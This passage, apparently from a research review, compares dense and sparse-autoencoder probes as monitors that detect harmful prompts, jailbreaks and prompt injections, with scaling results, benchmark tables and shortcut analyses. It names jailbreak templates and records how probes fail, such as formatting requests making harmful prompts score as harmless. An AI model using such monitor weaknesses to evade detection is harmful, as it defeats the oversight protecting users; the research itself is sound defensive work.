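There are two more reasons not to treat these results as a measure of robustness to jailbreaks. Some of the most common wrappers are fairly ordinary role-play prompts, such as those about a chess player and a make-up artist. The 20 models are also base models, which have no safety training for a jailbreak to overcome. The experiment tests whether a probe can detect harm despite distracting text, which is only part of the problem when an attack succeeds against a chat model.

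### Predicting the next model

The laws would be most useful if they could predict how well a probe will work on a larger model before anyone trains it. Wu and Wei fitted them on at least three of a family's smallest models, then predicted probe error on the next size up. Of the 72 predictions made with the largest number of labels, 72% were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05.

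A margin of 0.02 is large when the error is only 0.05, and neighbouring models often have similar errors. A fairer test compares the law with the simple guess that the next model will have the same error as the previous one. The law's predictions were within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for the simple guess.

The size law also predicted error fairly well across larger gaps in model size. Its predictions for the 32B and 72B models, based only on the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models, were within 0.02 of the actual error in 68% of cases, compared with 23% when assuming no change. Predictions were less reliable with fewer labels. Across the whole range from 32 labels to a million, only 47% of predictions for the next model size up were within 0.02.

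The laws were fitted on base models, but operators monitor chat models. Wu and Wei compared the two using the last-token probe on the truth task. The chat versions of Qwen2.5 had a lower error than the base versions at every size and improved with size at a similar rate, with an α of 0.30 compared with 0.27. But the laws fitted on the base models overestimated the chat models' error in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average.

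Tests of harm probes also suggest that base models are a reasonable guide to how well a probe will rank harmful prompts above harmless ones on derived models, but not to how well it will work in deployment. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes trained on base models from four families kept a similar AUROC on the chat and reasoning models derived from them. On an independent set of prompts, however, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

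The size of a mixture-of-experts model is ambiguous because the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N could be the total or the active number. One Qwen3.5 model has 35B parameters in total and about 3B active ones. For its last-token probe on the truth task, the size law predicts an error of 0.028 from the total and 0.089 from the active number. The measured error was 0.044, between the two. Wu and Wei leave open which number to use.

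### Size or family?

Wu and Wei found that the fitted error fell as models grew in all 30 combinations of task and family. The rate of decline and the error at a given size both varied widely. The table compares the families on the truth task, with the floors at 8B calculated from the published fits.

| Family | Models tested | Change in floor per doubling | Floor at 8B | Labels to get halfway to the floor at 8B |
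|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | −24% | 0.057 | 140 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | −21% | 0.072 | 440 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | −7% | 0.086 | 510 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | −14% | 0.094 | 1,200 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | −11% | 0.106 | 1,000 |

Switching families can therefore affect error as much as a very large change in size. An 8B Qwen3.5 model would have about the same error as the 72B Qwen2.5 model. Someone who credited size for the whole improvement from a small OLMo to a large Qwen3.5 would badly overestimate its effect.

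Training may explain part of the difference between families. Wu and Wei tested the last-token probe on OLMo-3 7B at several points during the model's training. The error on the truth task fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.111 in the released base model, with no change in size.

Comparing two sizes from one family avoids this problem, but two sizes aren't enough to measure a trend. When Wu and Wei refitted the size law to neighbouring pairs of Qwen2.5 models, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, where a negative α means the error rises with size. When they fitted it to four neighbouring sizes, covering a roughly tenfold range or more, α stayed between 0.17 and 0.25. The slope for OLMo-3 comes from only two models, so it is particularly uncertain.

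### Larger models on new datasets

The advantage of larger models mostly disappears when probes are tested on new datasets. Wang and colleagues tested three model families, using two or three sizes of each. The table gives their results for probes trained on harmful prompts from BeaverTailsEval and harmless ones from Alpaca.

| Model | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught | Harmless Dolly prompts flagged |
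|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 29.5% | 34.2% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 13.0% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.5% | 12.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30.5% | 43.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.0% | 36.2% | 12.4% |

Probes on the larger Gemma and Llama models caught fewer harmful prompts than probes on the smaller ones, while among the Qwen models, the probe on the middle-sized one caught the most. For Gemma and Llama, false alarms stayed the same or rose. A stricter threshold would have reduced them, so it doesn't explain the drop in detection. The probe on Gemma 27B flagged a larger share of harmless Dolly prompts than of harmful HarmBench prompts.

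Training on ForbiddenQuestions instead gave a similar result for Gemma and Llama. Recall on HarmBench fell from 7.5% on the smaller Gemma model to zero on the larger one, and from 7.5% to 0.5% between the two Llama models. For Qwen, it rose slightly with size, from 0.5% to 2.5%.

Fomin trained on far more varied data and got much better results, which at first seem to improve with size:

| Model | AUROC under leave-one-dataset-out testing |
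|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5 2B | 0.829 |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.910 |

The two smallest models are both Qwens and the three larger ones aren't, so the jump in AUROC from 0.845 to 0.912 could come from model size or model family. AUROC rose by 0.016 from the smaller Qwen model to the larger one and fell by 0.002 from the smaller Llama model to the larger one. The two Llama models also come from different releases, 3.1 and 3.3.

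The nearly identical Llama averages hide large differences between kinds of attack. The next table gives accuracy for probes on the last layer.

| Held-out dataset | Mainly contains | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 90.8% | 98.5% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 42.8% | 51.7% |
| WildJailbreak | Jailbreaks | 78.6% | 90.5% |
| InjecAgent | Injections in tool output | 98.9% | 64.8% |
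| BIPIA | Injections in emails, code and tables | 63.1% | 42.1% |

The 70B model did better on harmful requests and jailbreaks, and it flagged fewer prompts in all five harmless datasets. It did much worse on these two injection datasets, one of which is the largest in the collection. This is some evidence that size helps harm detection in particular, although other choices matter at least as much. For example, reading the 8B model at a different token raised its recall on HarmBench to 65%, well above the 70B model's result here.

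A larger model doesn't solve the problem of choosing a threshold either. Gemma 27B had the highest AUROC of the five models, but its accuracy at the default threshold was 68.3%, compared with 81.8% for Llama 8B.

The detector that Yin and colleagues tested on jailbreaks also showed no steady gain across three sizes of Gemma.

### Why clearer signals don't guarantee better probes

These results are compatible because they measure different things. Minimal pairs measure how well a probe can detect harm when its training data contain few other cues. Performance on new datasets also depends on which cues the probe learned, and a larger model may represent misleading cues more clearly too.

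For example, suppose an activation has two entries, the first reflecting harm and the second reflecting phrasing. In a small model, the harmful training prompts average (1, 2) and the harmless ones average (−1, −2), because the harmful prompts are all phrased as commands and the harmless ones aren't. The probe's weights are the difference between these means, (2, 4), and its threshold is zero. A harmful prompt that isn't phrased as a command has the activation (1, −2) and scores 2 − 8 = −6, so the probe misses it.

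Now suppose a larger model doubles both signals. The probe's weights become (4, 8), and the same prompt's activation becomes (2, −4). The prompt now scores 8 − 32 = −24, so the probe misses it by a wider margin, even though the harm signal is twice as strong.

With minimal pairs, both classes contain the same phrasing, so the second weight is zero. The prompt then scores 2 in the small model and 8 in the larger one. If the random variation between prompts stays the same, the larger model now gives the better probe.

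This explanation fits Wang and colleagues' finding that models recognised nearly all the harmful prompts when asked directly, while probes on those models missed most of them. The amount of training data may matter as well. Activations in Qwen2.5 grow from 896 numbers at 0.5B to 8,192 at 72B, but these probes had at most 1,000 training prompts. When activations have many more numbers than there are prompts, many different boundaries can separate the training data perfectly, and most of them need not reflect whether a prompt is harmful.

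The explanation is still untested. Wu and Wei don't report how probes trained on their minimal pairs perform on outside datasets, so nobody knows whether larger models would still have an advantage there.

Results from a related task suggest that careful training data can help probes on models of several sizes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They had GPT-4o write varied training examples and removed those whose labels could be guessed from single words. On six outside datasets, probes on Llama-3.3-70B ranked conversations about as well as separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and probes on smaller models performed similarly.

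Even on the 70B model, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding 32 labelled examples from each new setting significantly improved the probes' AUROC. An operator with a weak probe may therefore gain more from labelling a few examples from their own setting than from using a larger model.

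## Do sparse features detect harm as well as full activations?

Sparse features usually don't detect harm as well as full activations. The most direct comparison is in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2025. A dense probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on unfamiliar data, and sparse probes did worse. Some studies of other tasks found advantages for SAE features, but the clearest advantages came from probes that could use every feature, not just a few. Sparse features have been more helpful for showing what a probe has learned.

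### Why a sparse probe might do better

Dense probes can fail on new data because they learn shortcuts. Researchers hoped that sparse probes would avoid this, based on three assumptions:

- The model represents harm with a few concepts, such as danger, violence and deception.
- The SAE isolates those concepts, so that each has its own feature or a small group of features.
- A probe limited to a few features will rely on those concepts and not on shortcuts.

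If all three assumptions are true, a role-play story could change much of an activation while the features for danger or violence stayed active, and the probe would still flag the request. But any of them could be false.

**Harm may involve many concepts.** *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) describes SAE features that divide harm in several ways at once. Some depend on the action, such as creating or distributing something. Others depend on the type of content, such as disinformation, or on whether the request is a direct command or a story. One feature responded to nearly every category of harm but seemed to have little effect on its own, possibly because neighbouring features covered the same categories.

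A probe with few features can miss some harmful requests, even if those features are never active in harmless ones. Suppose a probe's only feature is active in 30% of harmful requests and in no harmless ones. Those 30% always rank above the harmless requests, while the other 70% tie with them. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.30 + 0.70/2 = 0.65. Adding features that cover another 50% of the harmful requests raises it to 0.90. But if a new dataset contains other kinds of harm and the same features cover only half of its harmful requests, the AUROC falls to 0.75.

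**The SAE may not isolate the concepts.** *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five SAE designs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. None identified the features perfectly, even though the data exactly followed the assumptions behind SAEs.

In real models, a feature can also be narrower than it appears. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that detected mentions of a living room in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the text into French, the feature's AUROC fell to 0.64 because it responded to the English phrase rather than the idea. A harm feature with the same weakness would miss a translated harmful request.

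Even without translation, the active features depend on what surrounds a request. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, altered 1,000 prompts by adding irrelevant context or formatting, or by making small edits to the punctuation or wording. In all 27 SAEs they tested, the added context and formatting caused larger consistent changes in the features than the small edits did. When they measured how such changes affect safety classifiers that use SAE features, at most 20 features accounted for 43% of the total effect on Gemma 3 4B and 56% on Llama 3.1 8B. A sparse probe that relies on those features could therefore be quite sensitive to harmless changes in presentation.

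**A sparse probe can still learn shortcuts.** An SAE may have features for punctuation and formatting as well as for danger. The usual method selects the features whose average values differ most between harmful and harmless prompts, regardless of what those features mean. Suppose a feature for weapons is active in 40% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones, while a feature for question marks is active in none of the harmful prompts and 60% of the harmless ones. If both features have a value of 1 whenever they are active, the averages differ by 0.38 for weapons and 0.60 for question marks, so a probe limited to one feature would detect question marks.

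### The Google DeepMind test

Smith and colleagues wanted to know whether SAEs were useful enough to justify more research. They chose harm detection on unfamiliar data because they expected sparse probes to have an advantage there.

The experiments tested probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, mainly at layer 20, which gave the most reliable results. The probes were trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 1,014 from the same distribution and 3,850 from a different one. The harm labels didn't depend on whether the model refused the request, so the probes had to detect harm rather than refusal.

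| | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench and Alpaca | AdvBench, a benchmark of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | AIM, a role-play prompt, a GCG suffix and a "cocky genius" persona | "Evil confidant" and a prompt known as "Pliny" |
| Harmless transformations | Count the words; ignore this instruction | Repeat in capitals; list synonyms |

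The harmless transformations kept the text of a harmful request but changed what the user was asking for, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous question contains. These prompts serve as hard negatives. When jailbreaks of one type differed in strength, the researchers trained on the weaker ones to make the test harder.

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and the familiar test data, and 0.999 on the new data. An AUROC of 0.999 means that recall on the new data must be at least about 90% at a 1% false-positive rate, if the threshold is set on that data. At that rate, every missed harmful prompt scores below at least 1% of the harmless ones, so missing more than 10% of the harmful prompts would put more than 0.1% of all harmful–harmless pairs in the wrong order and bring the AUROC below 0.999. Recall could be lower with a threshold chosen on the training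 data.

This result is much better than what dense probes achieved in the leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) tests, where Fomin's main probe had an AUROC of 0.912. One likely reason is that Smith and colleagues trained on jailbreaks and hard negatives and removed formatting differences between the datasets. Their new data also resembled the training data in some ways. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests, and "evil confidant" is a persona template like AIM.

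Sparse probes did worse than the dense probe. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With five or more features, sparse probes came close to the dense probe, and with enough features they were almost perfect on familiar data. But they lost more accuracy than the dense probe on new data, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Whether the researchers chose features by comparing averages or with a logistic regression that penalises using many features made little difference.

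The sparse probes performed worse than the dense probe. The dense probe was so close to perfect that a sparse probe could hardly have done better.

### Were the SAEs trained on the wrong text?

The first SAEs in the experiment came from Gemma Scope, Google's earlier public collection. They were trained on the chat model's activations from pretraining text formatted as user messages. This training data included none of the model's own replies, so the SAEs might lack features that matter in conversations.

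Smith and colleagues tried training new SAEs entirely on chat data and fine-tuning the existing ones on it. Both helped by similar amounts. The best single feature from a fine-tuned SAE came close to the dense probe in some cases, but overall fine-tuning closed only about half the gap.

More specialised training didn't help further. Adding the probes' own training prompts to the SAE's training data made no significant difference. Neither did resetting some of the SAE's features so they could learn something new.

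### What the SAE leaves out

Smith and colleagues tested whether the SAEs themselves lost information about harm by training a dense probe on ĥ, the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. This probe has as many inputs as an ordinary dense probe and isn't limited to a set number of SAE features. If it does worse than the ordinary probe, the SAE must have lost or distorted something useful.

The table gives the drop in performance compared with a probe on the original activations.

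| SAE | Training data | Familiar test data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss hardly matters on familiar data, but on new data it is about 27 times as large for the original SAE and 16 times as large for the fine-tuned one. This may be because several cues separate the familiar examples, so a probe can work without the ones the SAE discards, but some of the remaining cues fail on new data.

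An SAE can lose a harm signal even when its reconstruction is very accurate, because SAE training reduces the total error without giving extra weight to the direction that carries harm. For example, the harmful activation (2, 1, 5) from the first section scored 0.5 with weights (2, −1, 0) and constant −2.5. If the SAE reconstructs it as (1.5, 1.2, 5), the squared error is 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29, less than 1% of the activation's squared length of 30. But the score falls to 3 − 1.2 − 2.5 = −0.7, so the same probe misses the request.

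Smith and colleagues trained a new probe on the reconstructions, which can correct for some of this distortion. The drop that remained is therefore good evidence that these SAEs lost information that a linear probe could use to detect harm.

### The same comparison on 113 tasks

SAEs might do worse at harm detection than at most other tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues compared sparse and dense probes on 113 classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one statement follows from another. Their main results are for Gemma 2 9B, also at layer 20.

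They asked whether a researcher who already had five ordinary probing methods would gain anything by adding sparse probes. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUROC on separate test data. They then repeated the process with sparse probes among the options. Choosing the method on validation data avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs, reporting the one with the best test score and concluding that SAEs are better.

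With plenty of balanced data, the selection process picked a sparse probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder by using very few examples or making one class rare, but sparse probes still brought no meaningful improvement. Sparse probes also did not meaningfully outperform a dense logistic regression when both were trained on wrongly labelled data.

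Eight of the tasks tested probes on altered data, for example in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Here too, sparse probes often did worse than dense ones.

The comparison depends partly on which tokens each probe can read. When both kinds read only the last token, sparse probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues then gave the sparse probes each feature's highest value across the whole prompt, while the dense probes still read one token. On a sample of 60 datasets, the sparse probes' share of wins rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the dense probes could use attention pooling to read the whole prompt too, so more than half of the sparse probes' apparent advantage had come from reading more tokens.

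### Studies that favour SAE features

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported some of the best results for sparse probes in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, though they call the work preliminary. They trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about bioweapons, using each feature's highest value over the prompt as input. The training data for their SAEs included extra biology text.

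On synthetic prompts translated into other languages or encoded, for example in Base64, the classifier that used SAE features had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for one that used raw activations. On prompts written by people, raw activations were slightly better. The raw-activation classifier may also have been too weak a baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that it used the highest value of each activation entry across tokens, which works poorly for raw activations.

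The Anthropic team also added the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, to the sparse classifier's inputs. Where SAE features alone had done worse than raw activations, the classifier now did as well, which fits the DeepMind finding that SAEs leave out useful information. More surprisingly, the residual alone did about as well as the features. This may be because the penalty in SAE training makes features weaker than they should be, leaving some of each feature's signal in the residual.

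Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, found mixed results at OpenAI with a version of GPT-4o. On data similar to the training data, sparse probes that pooled over tokens detected harassment and violence better than dense probes on the last token. With enough training data, sparse probes using only ten features were competitive for harassment. When the data changed from English to other languages, or from single messages to conversations, sparse probes transferred worse than dense ones in two of the four comparisons, most clearly in the change of language. Bricken and colleagues had found the opposite for translated prompts, so it remains unclear how well SAE features transfer to new languages.

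The strongest result for sparse probes comes from a different task. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector of personal data, such as names and addresses, in messages to an AI agent run by the Japanese company Rakuten. To protect users' privacy, the developers trained the probes on synthetic messages and then tested them on real ones, in English and Japanese. Sparse probes found a much larger share of the personal data in real messages than dense probes did. They also beat dense probes with attention pooling, which learn how much weight to give each token, so a poor choice of tokens for the dense probes doesn't explain the result.

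However, sparse probes had no advantage on English-only data, and a small language model fine-tuned for the task did as well or better. Goodfire suggests that its results differ from earlier ones because the change from synthetic to real data may have been larger, the SAE had fewer features relative to the size of the activation, and the probes labelled individual tokens instead of whole prompts. A phone number is also much easier to define than a harmful request.

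*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) studied a more abstract concept on Gemma 2: whether a question can be answered from the information given. On familiar kinds of question, the best single features were right about 80% of the time and dense probes about 90%. Both were unreliable on new kinds. The best features did well on solvable and unsolvable equations but badly on yes/no questions, while the dense probe did badly on questions about celebrities.

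Some SAE features worked in the new domains, but the search on the original training data hadn't selected them. An SAE can therefore contain a useful feature that can't be found without labelled examples from the new domain. Combining several of the selected features improved accuracy on familiar questions but didn't beat the best single feature on new ones.

| Study | Task | SAE features available to the probe | Better on new data |
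|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Harmful requests | 1 to 50 | Dense |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Eight varied tasks | Up to 128 | Usually dense |
| Tillman and Mossing | Harassment and violence | Usually 1,000 | Dense in two of four comparisons |
| Heindrich and colleagues | Answerable questions | One or a small group | Neither consistently |
| Bricken and colleagues | Bioweapons prompts | All | Sparse on translated and encoded prompts, dense slightly on human-written ones |
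| Goodfire | Personal data | All | Sparse |

The clearest wins for SAE features came from classifiers that could use all of them. This supports SAEs somewhat, but not the idea that a probe works better when limited to a few concepts. The studies also differ in task, model and SAE, so the number of features may not explain the difference in results.

### Is this a fair test of SAEs?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that sparse probing doesn't test whether SAEs decompose activations well. Even if an SAE split every activation perfectly into concepts that people understand, he argued, a probe on a few of those concepts might not generalise to new data any better than a dense probe. He thought the experiments instead test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, and that the arguments for this claim were weak to begin with.

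Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind study, replied that this experiment was only one reason he had lost confidence in SAEs. His other reasons included failures on different tasks, known flaws such as missing features, and the shortage of convincing successes. He also argued that people need to detect harmful intent. In his view, if dense probes can find it and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs whether the model lacks a single concept of harm or the SAE failed to learn it. He would have accepted slightly worse performance, but thought a large gap meant the SAE hadn't found the right concepts.

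Marks is right that failing to beat a dense probe is weak evidence about an SAE's quality. The reconstruction test is different because it doesn't limit the number of features. A perfect SAE would reproduce the activation exactly, so the probe would perform just as well on the reconstruction. The drop of 0.039 to 0.048 on new data is therefore evidence against the quality of these particular SAEs.

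An experiment on artificial data suggests how much a better decomposition could help. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) mixed known concepts into shorter activation vectors and left certain combinations out of the training data. The task was to detect one concept in the missing combinations. This resembles a jailbreak test, where a familiar kind of harm appears in an unfamiliar setting.

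When the researchers supplied the true direction of every concept and searched for the best sparse combination of directions for each input, a classifier trained on the result was about 97% accurate on the new combinations. With up to 500 concepts, learning the directions by a classical method gave about 92% accuracy, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations. SAEs had no consistent advantage over the linear probe. Replacing their encoders with the slower search barely helped, because the SAEs had learned the wrong directions.

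So a good enough decomposition can beat a dense probe, at least when the label depends on a single concept, as it did by design here. Nobody has shown that harm depends on a single concept. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested their method on real activations from two small models. On familiar data, it beat dense probes by an average of only about 0.2 percentage points.

Marks thinks a fairer test would let people choose which features a probe may use, based on their understanding of those features. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three tasks where sparse probes had done badly on altered data. They had a language model rank eight features by relevance, with those that looked like shortcuts placed last. On two of the tasks, keeping only the top feature raised AUROC on the altered data by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the probes had lost. Fomin deleted suspected shortcut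 features from harm probes, which also helped little or not at all. These attempts relied on quick judgements about features, so more careful selection might still help.

### Using sparse features to find shortcuts

A sparse probe can be easier to understand even when it detects harm less well. Smith and colleagues found that one of the features that best separated their harmful and harmless training prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions; the harmful prompts were all instructions. They also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them before the main experiment.

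This cleaning also helped the dense probe, which would probably have learned the same shortcuts without it. The dense probe reached 0.999 partly because SAE features had revealed the faults in the data, so the comparison understates the value of SAEs.

Bricken and colleagues found a similar shortcut in their bioweapons data. One SAE feature responded to requests for academic formatting, which were more common in the harmless training prompts, and the sparse classifier treated it as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless. When they added formatting requests to 300 harmful prompts, both the sparse and the dense classifier rated almost all of them as harmless. Phrases that the researchers found by inspecting the raw activations had far less effect.

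Dense probes can also reveal such problems. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to discover that the AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop, while the human ones tended to end with a space. They then ran a dense probe over a large collection of other text and found that it, too, responded most strongly to punctuation. But a dense probe combines everything it has learned into one score, so a stronger shortcut may hide a weaker one, whereas SAE features can be inspected one at a time.

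Feature descriptions also need checking, because language models usually write them and can get them wrong. One feature was described as responding to researchers' names, but it identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989.

This kind of inspection is about the data, so the SAE doesn't have to belong to the monitored model. Smith and colleagues suggest using a model that already has SAEs, such as Gemma 2, to check a dataset before training a probe on a larger model. An operator can then use sparse features to clean the training data and a dense probe to detect harm.

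## Is the comparison of sparse and dense probes the same in every model?

Dense probes do better on most of the models researchers have tested, but a sparse probe was more accurate on Gemma-3 27B. Even on the same model, Llama-3.1 8B, one study found a gap between dense and sparse probes five times as large as another did. Each model had its own SAE, so we can't tell from these results how much of the variation comes from the models themselves.

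The best-known comparisons provide little evidence on whether sparse and dense harm-detection probes compare the same way in every model. Smith and colleagues tested harm detection only on Gemma 2 9B, which was also the main model in the comparison on 113 tasks. According to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the core results of that comparison also held on Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, but the tasks covered a wide range of subjects and did not focus on harm detection.

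### Three models tested on new datasets

Fomin trained both sparse and dense probes in the leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) tests. On Llama-3.1 8B, the dense probe had an AUROC of 0.912 and the sparse probe 0.838. The dense probe used the last layer and the sparse probe used layer 27, the deepest one with an available SAE, but this doesn't explain the gap, because a dense probe at layer 27 did just as well. The table gives the accuracy of both kinds of probe at the same layer, with a threshold of 0.5.

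| Model | Dense probe | Sparse probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 82.3% | 74.5% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 68.3% | 76.2% |

The sparse probe's higher accuracy on Gemma may reflect a badly placed threshold for the dense probe, whose accuracy was low even though AUROC on Gemma was high. Fomin compares the two kinds of probe on Gemma only by accuracy, so the sparse probe may not rank prompts any better.

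For example, suppose a dense probe gives two harmful prompts scores of 0.45 and 0.40, and two harmless ones 0.10 and 0.05. Its AUROC is 1 because both harmful prompts score higher than both harmless ones, but at a threshold of 0.5 it misses both harmful prompts, so its accuracy is 50%. A sparse probe gives the same harmful prompts 0.9 and 0.3, and the harmless ones 0.4 and 0.1. Its AUROC is lower, at 0.75, but its accuracy at the same threshold is higher, at 75%.

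The averages also mix harmful requests with prompt injections, and the sparse and dense probes compare differently on the two. The next table gives accuracy on some of the held-out datasets, again with both probes at the same layer.

| Held-out dataset | Llama 8B, dense | Llama 8B, sparse | Llama 70B, dense | Llama 70B, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 89.0% | 92.9% | 97.7% | 98.5% |
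| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 44.8% | 36.2% | 45.5% | 47.0% |
| WildJailbreak (mostly jailbreaks) | 80.0% | 80.7% | 89.7% | 80.8% |
| BIPIA (mostly injections) | 59.9% | 26.1% | 59.5% | 49.5% |
| InjecAgent (injections) | 99.9% | 100% | 28.7% | 100% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 84.9% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 92.7% |

BIPIA makes up about a seventh of the prompts but accounts for 4.8 of the 7.8 points by which the dense probe leads on Llama 8B. On harmful requests and jailbreaks, neither kind of probe is consistently better. On HarmBench, the sparse probe does worse than the dense probe with the 8B model and slightly better with the 70B model. On WildJailbreak, the two are about equal with the 8B model, and the dense probe leads with the 70B model. The results for harm detection alone are therefore less clear than the overall averages.

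### Which features keep their weight?

Fomin also checked whether the features that a sparse probe relies on most are useful across datasets. A feature may have a large weight only because it helps with one dataset. If so, its weight should shrink when that dataset is missing from the training data. The retention score measures this:

retention = the smallest value, over all datasets, of (weight without that dataset) / (weight with all datasets)

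For example, suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 when the probe trains on all the datasets. Leaving out one dataset at a time changes the weight to 1.9, 2.1 and 0.4. The retention score is the smallest ratio to the original weight, 0.4/2.0 = 0.2. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if it keeps no more than half its weight.

By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama 8B (28%) are shortcuts, as are 22 of 50 on Gemma 27B (44%). Simpler checks would miss some of them, because six of the 14 on Llama are active at least 1.5 times as often in malicious prompts as in benign ones and so look like good detectors. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out.

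The percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, 14% of features count as shortcuts if features are required to keep 30% of their weight, and 56% do if the requirement is 70%. The difference between Llama and Gemma is smaller than that range, and the two SAEs also differ, so the difference is weak evidence that Gemma's representation of harm depends more on the dataset than Llama's does.

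A feature can also have a low retention score even if it responds to what the probe is meant to detect. If only one dataset contains attempts to extract a password, a feature that detects such attempts will lose weight when that dataset is left out. A feature can also lose weight because the probe has shifted that weight to another feature that carries the same information.

The share of shortcuts also doesn't predict which kind of probe does better. Gemma had more shortcuts, yet it is the model where the sparse probe was more accurate than the dense one. Fomin calculated retention only for SAE features, so the dense probe on Gemma may have relied even more on shortcuts.

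The SAE features make it easier to identify a prompt's source dataset. On Llama 8B, a classifier using them was correct 96.6% of the time, compared with 86.4% for one using the full activations at the same layer. This counts against the hope that sparse probes avoid shortcuts.

### Four models with four different SAEs

In *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, Rahman (2026) compared sparse and dense probes on four models, and the sparse probe did worse on every one. The benchmark, SAEGuardBench, covers six datasets and eight detection methods.

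| Model | Dense AUROC | Sparse AUROC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 | −0.237 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 | −0.213 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 | −0.391 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 | −0.051 |

The AUROC of 0.477 on Llama 8B is below chance, but not by enough to mean much. If the test set had 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, the AUROC of a probe that guessed at random would typically vary by about 0.04 around 0.5. Reversing the probe's answers would raise its score only to 0.523. The simplest explanation is that this probe learned nothing useful for the test data.

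Rahman's result is surprising because Fomin's sparse probe on the same model scored 0.838 on new datasets, so the model alone can't explain it. Rahman's probe may have learned a shortcut that disappeared or reversed in the test data. Or the SAE may not have suited the activations it received, for instance because it came from a different version of the model or was built for activations on a different scale.

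Rahman's explanation is that SAEs discard directions along which activations vary little overall but which separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. One direction that carries safety information accounted for 13% of the variation in the SAE's reconstructions but 58% of the variation in what the SAE failed to reconstruct. This fits the loss of information that Smith and colleagues found.

But that loss seems too small to explain a score of 0.477. A reconstruction is a weighted sum of SAE features plus a constant, so a linear probe that can use every feature can copy any linear probe on the reconstruction. In Smith and colleagues' tests, using reconstructions lowered scores on new data by no more than 0.048, about an eighth of Rahman's gap on Llama 8B. Either the SAE in Rahman's test lost far more, or something else lowered the score.

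Rahman also gave a probe both the SAE features and the full activations, and this combined probe recovered 88% to 106% of the dense probe's performance. This result doesn't test the explanation either, since the combined probe has all the information the dense probe has.

The gap between sparse and dense probes in the table falls from 0.391 on the 8B Llama to 0.051 on the 70B one, so sparse probes may catch up as models grow. In Fomin's results on the same two models, the dense probe's lead in accuracy also falls, from 7.8 points to 1.8, although more than half of that change comes from BIPIA.

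Neither study can show an effect of size, because the SAE changes along with the model. If the SAE were poor for Llama 8B and good for Llama 70B, the gap would shrink even if size made no difference. Rahman's four gaps don't shrink steadily with size (from smallest model to largest, they are 0.237, 0.213, 0.391 and 0.051), and the two Gemma models come from different generations, so they differ in more than size. The dense probe's perfect score on the 70B model also suggests that the test was too easy to measure the gap well on that model.

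### A more closely matched set of SAEs

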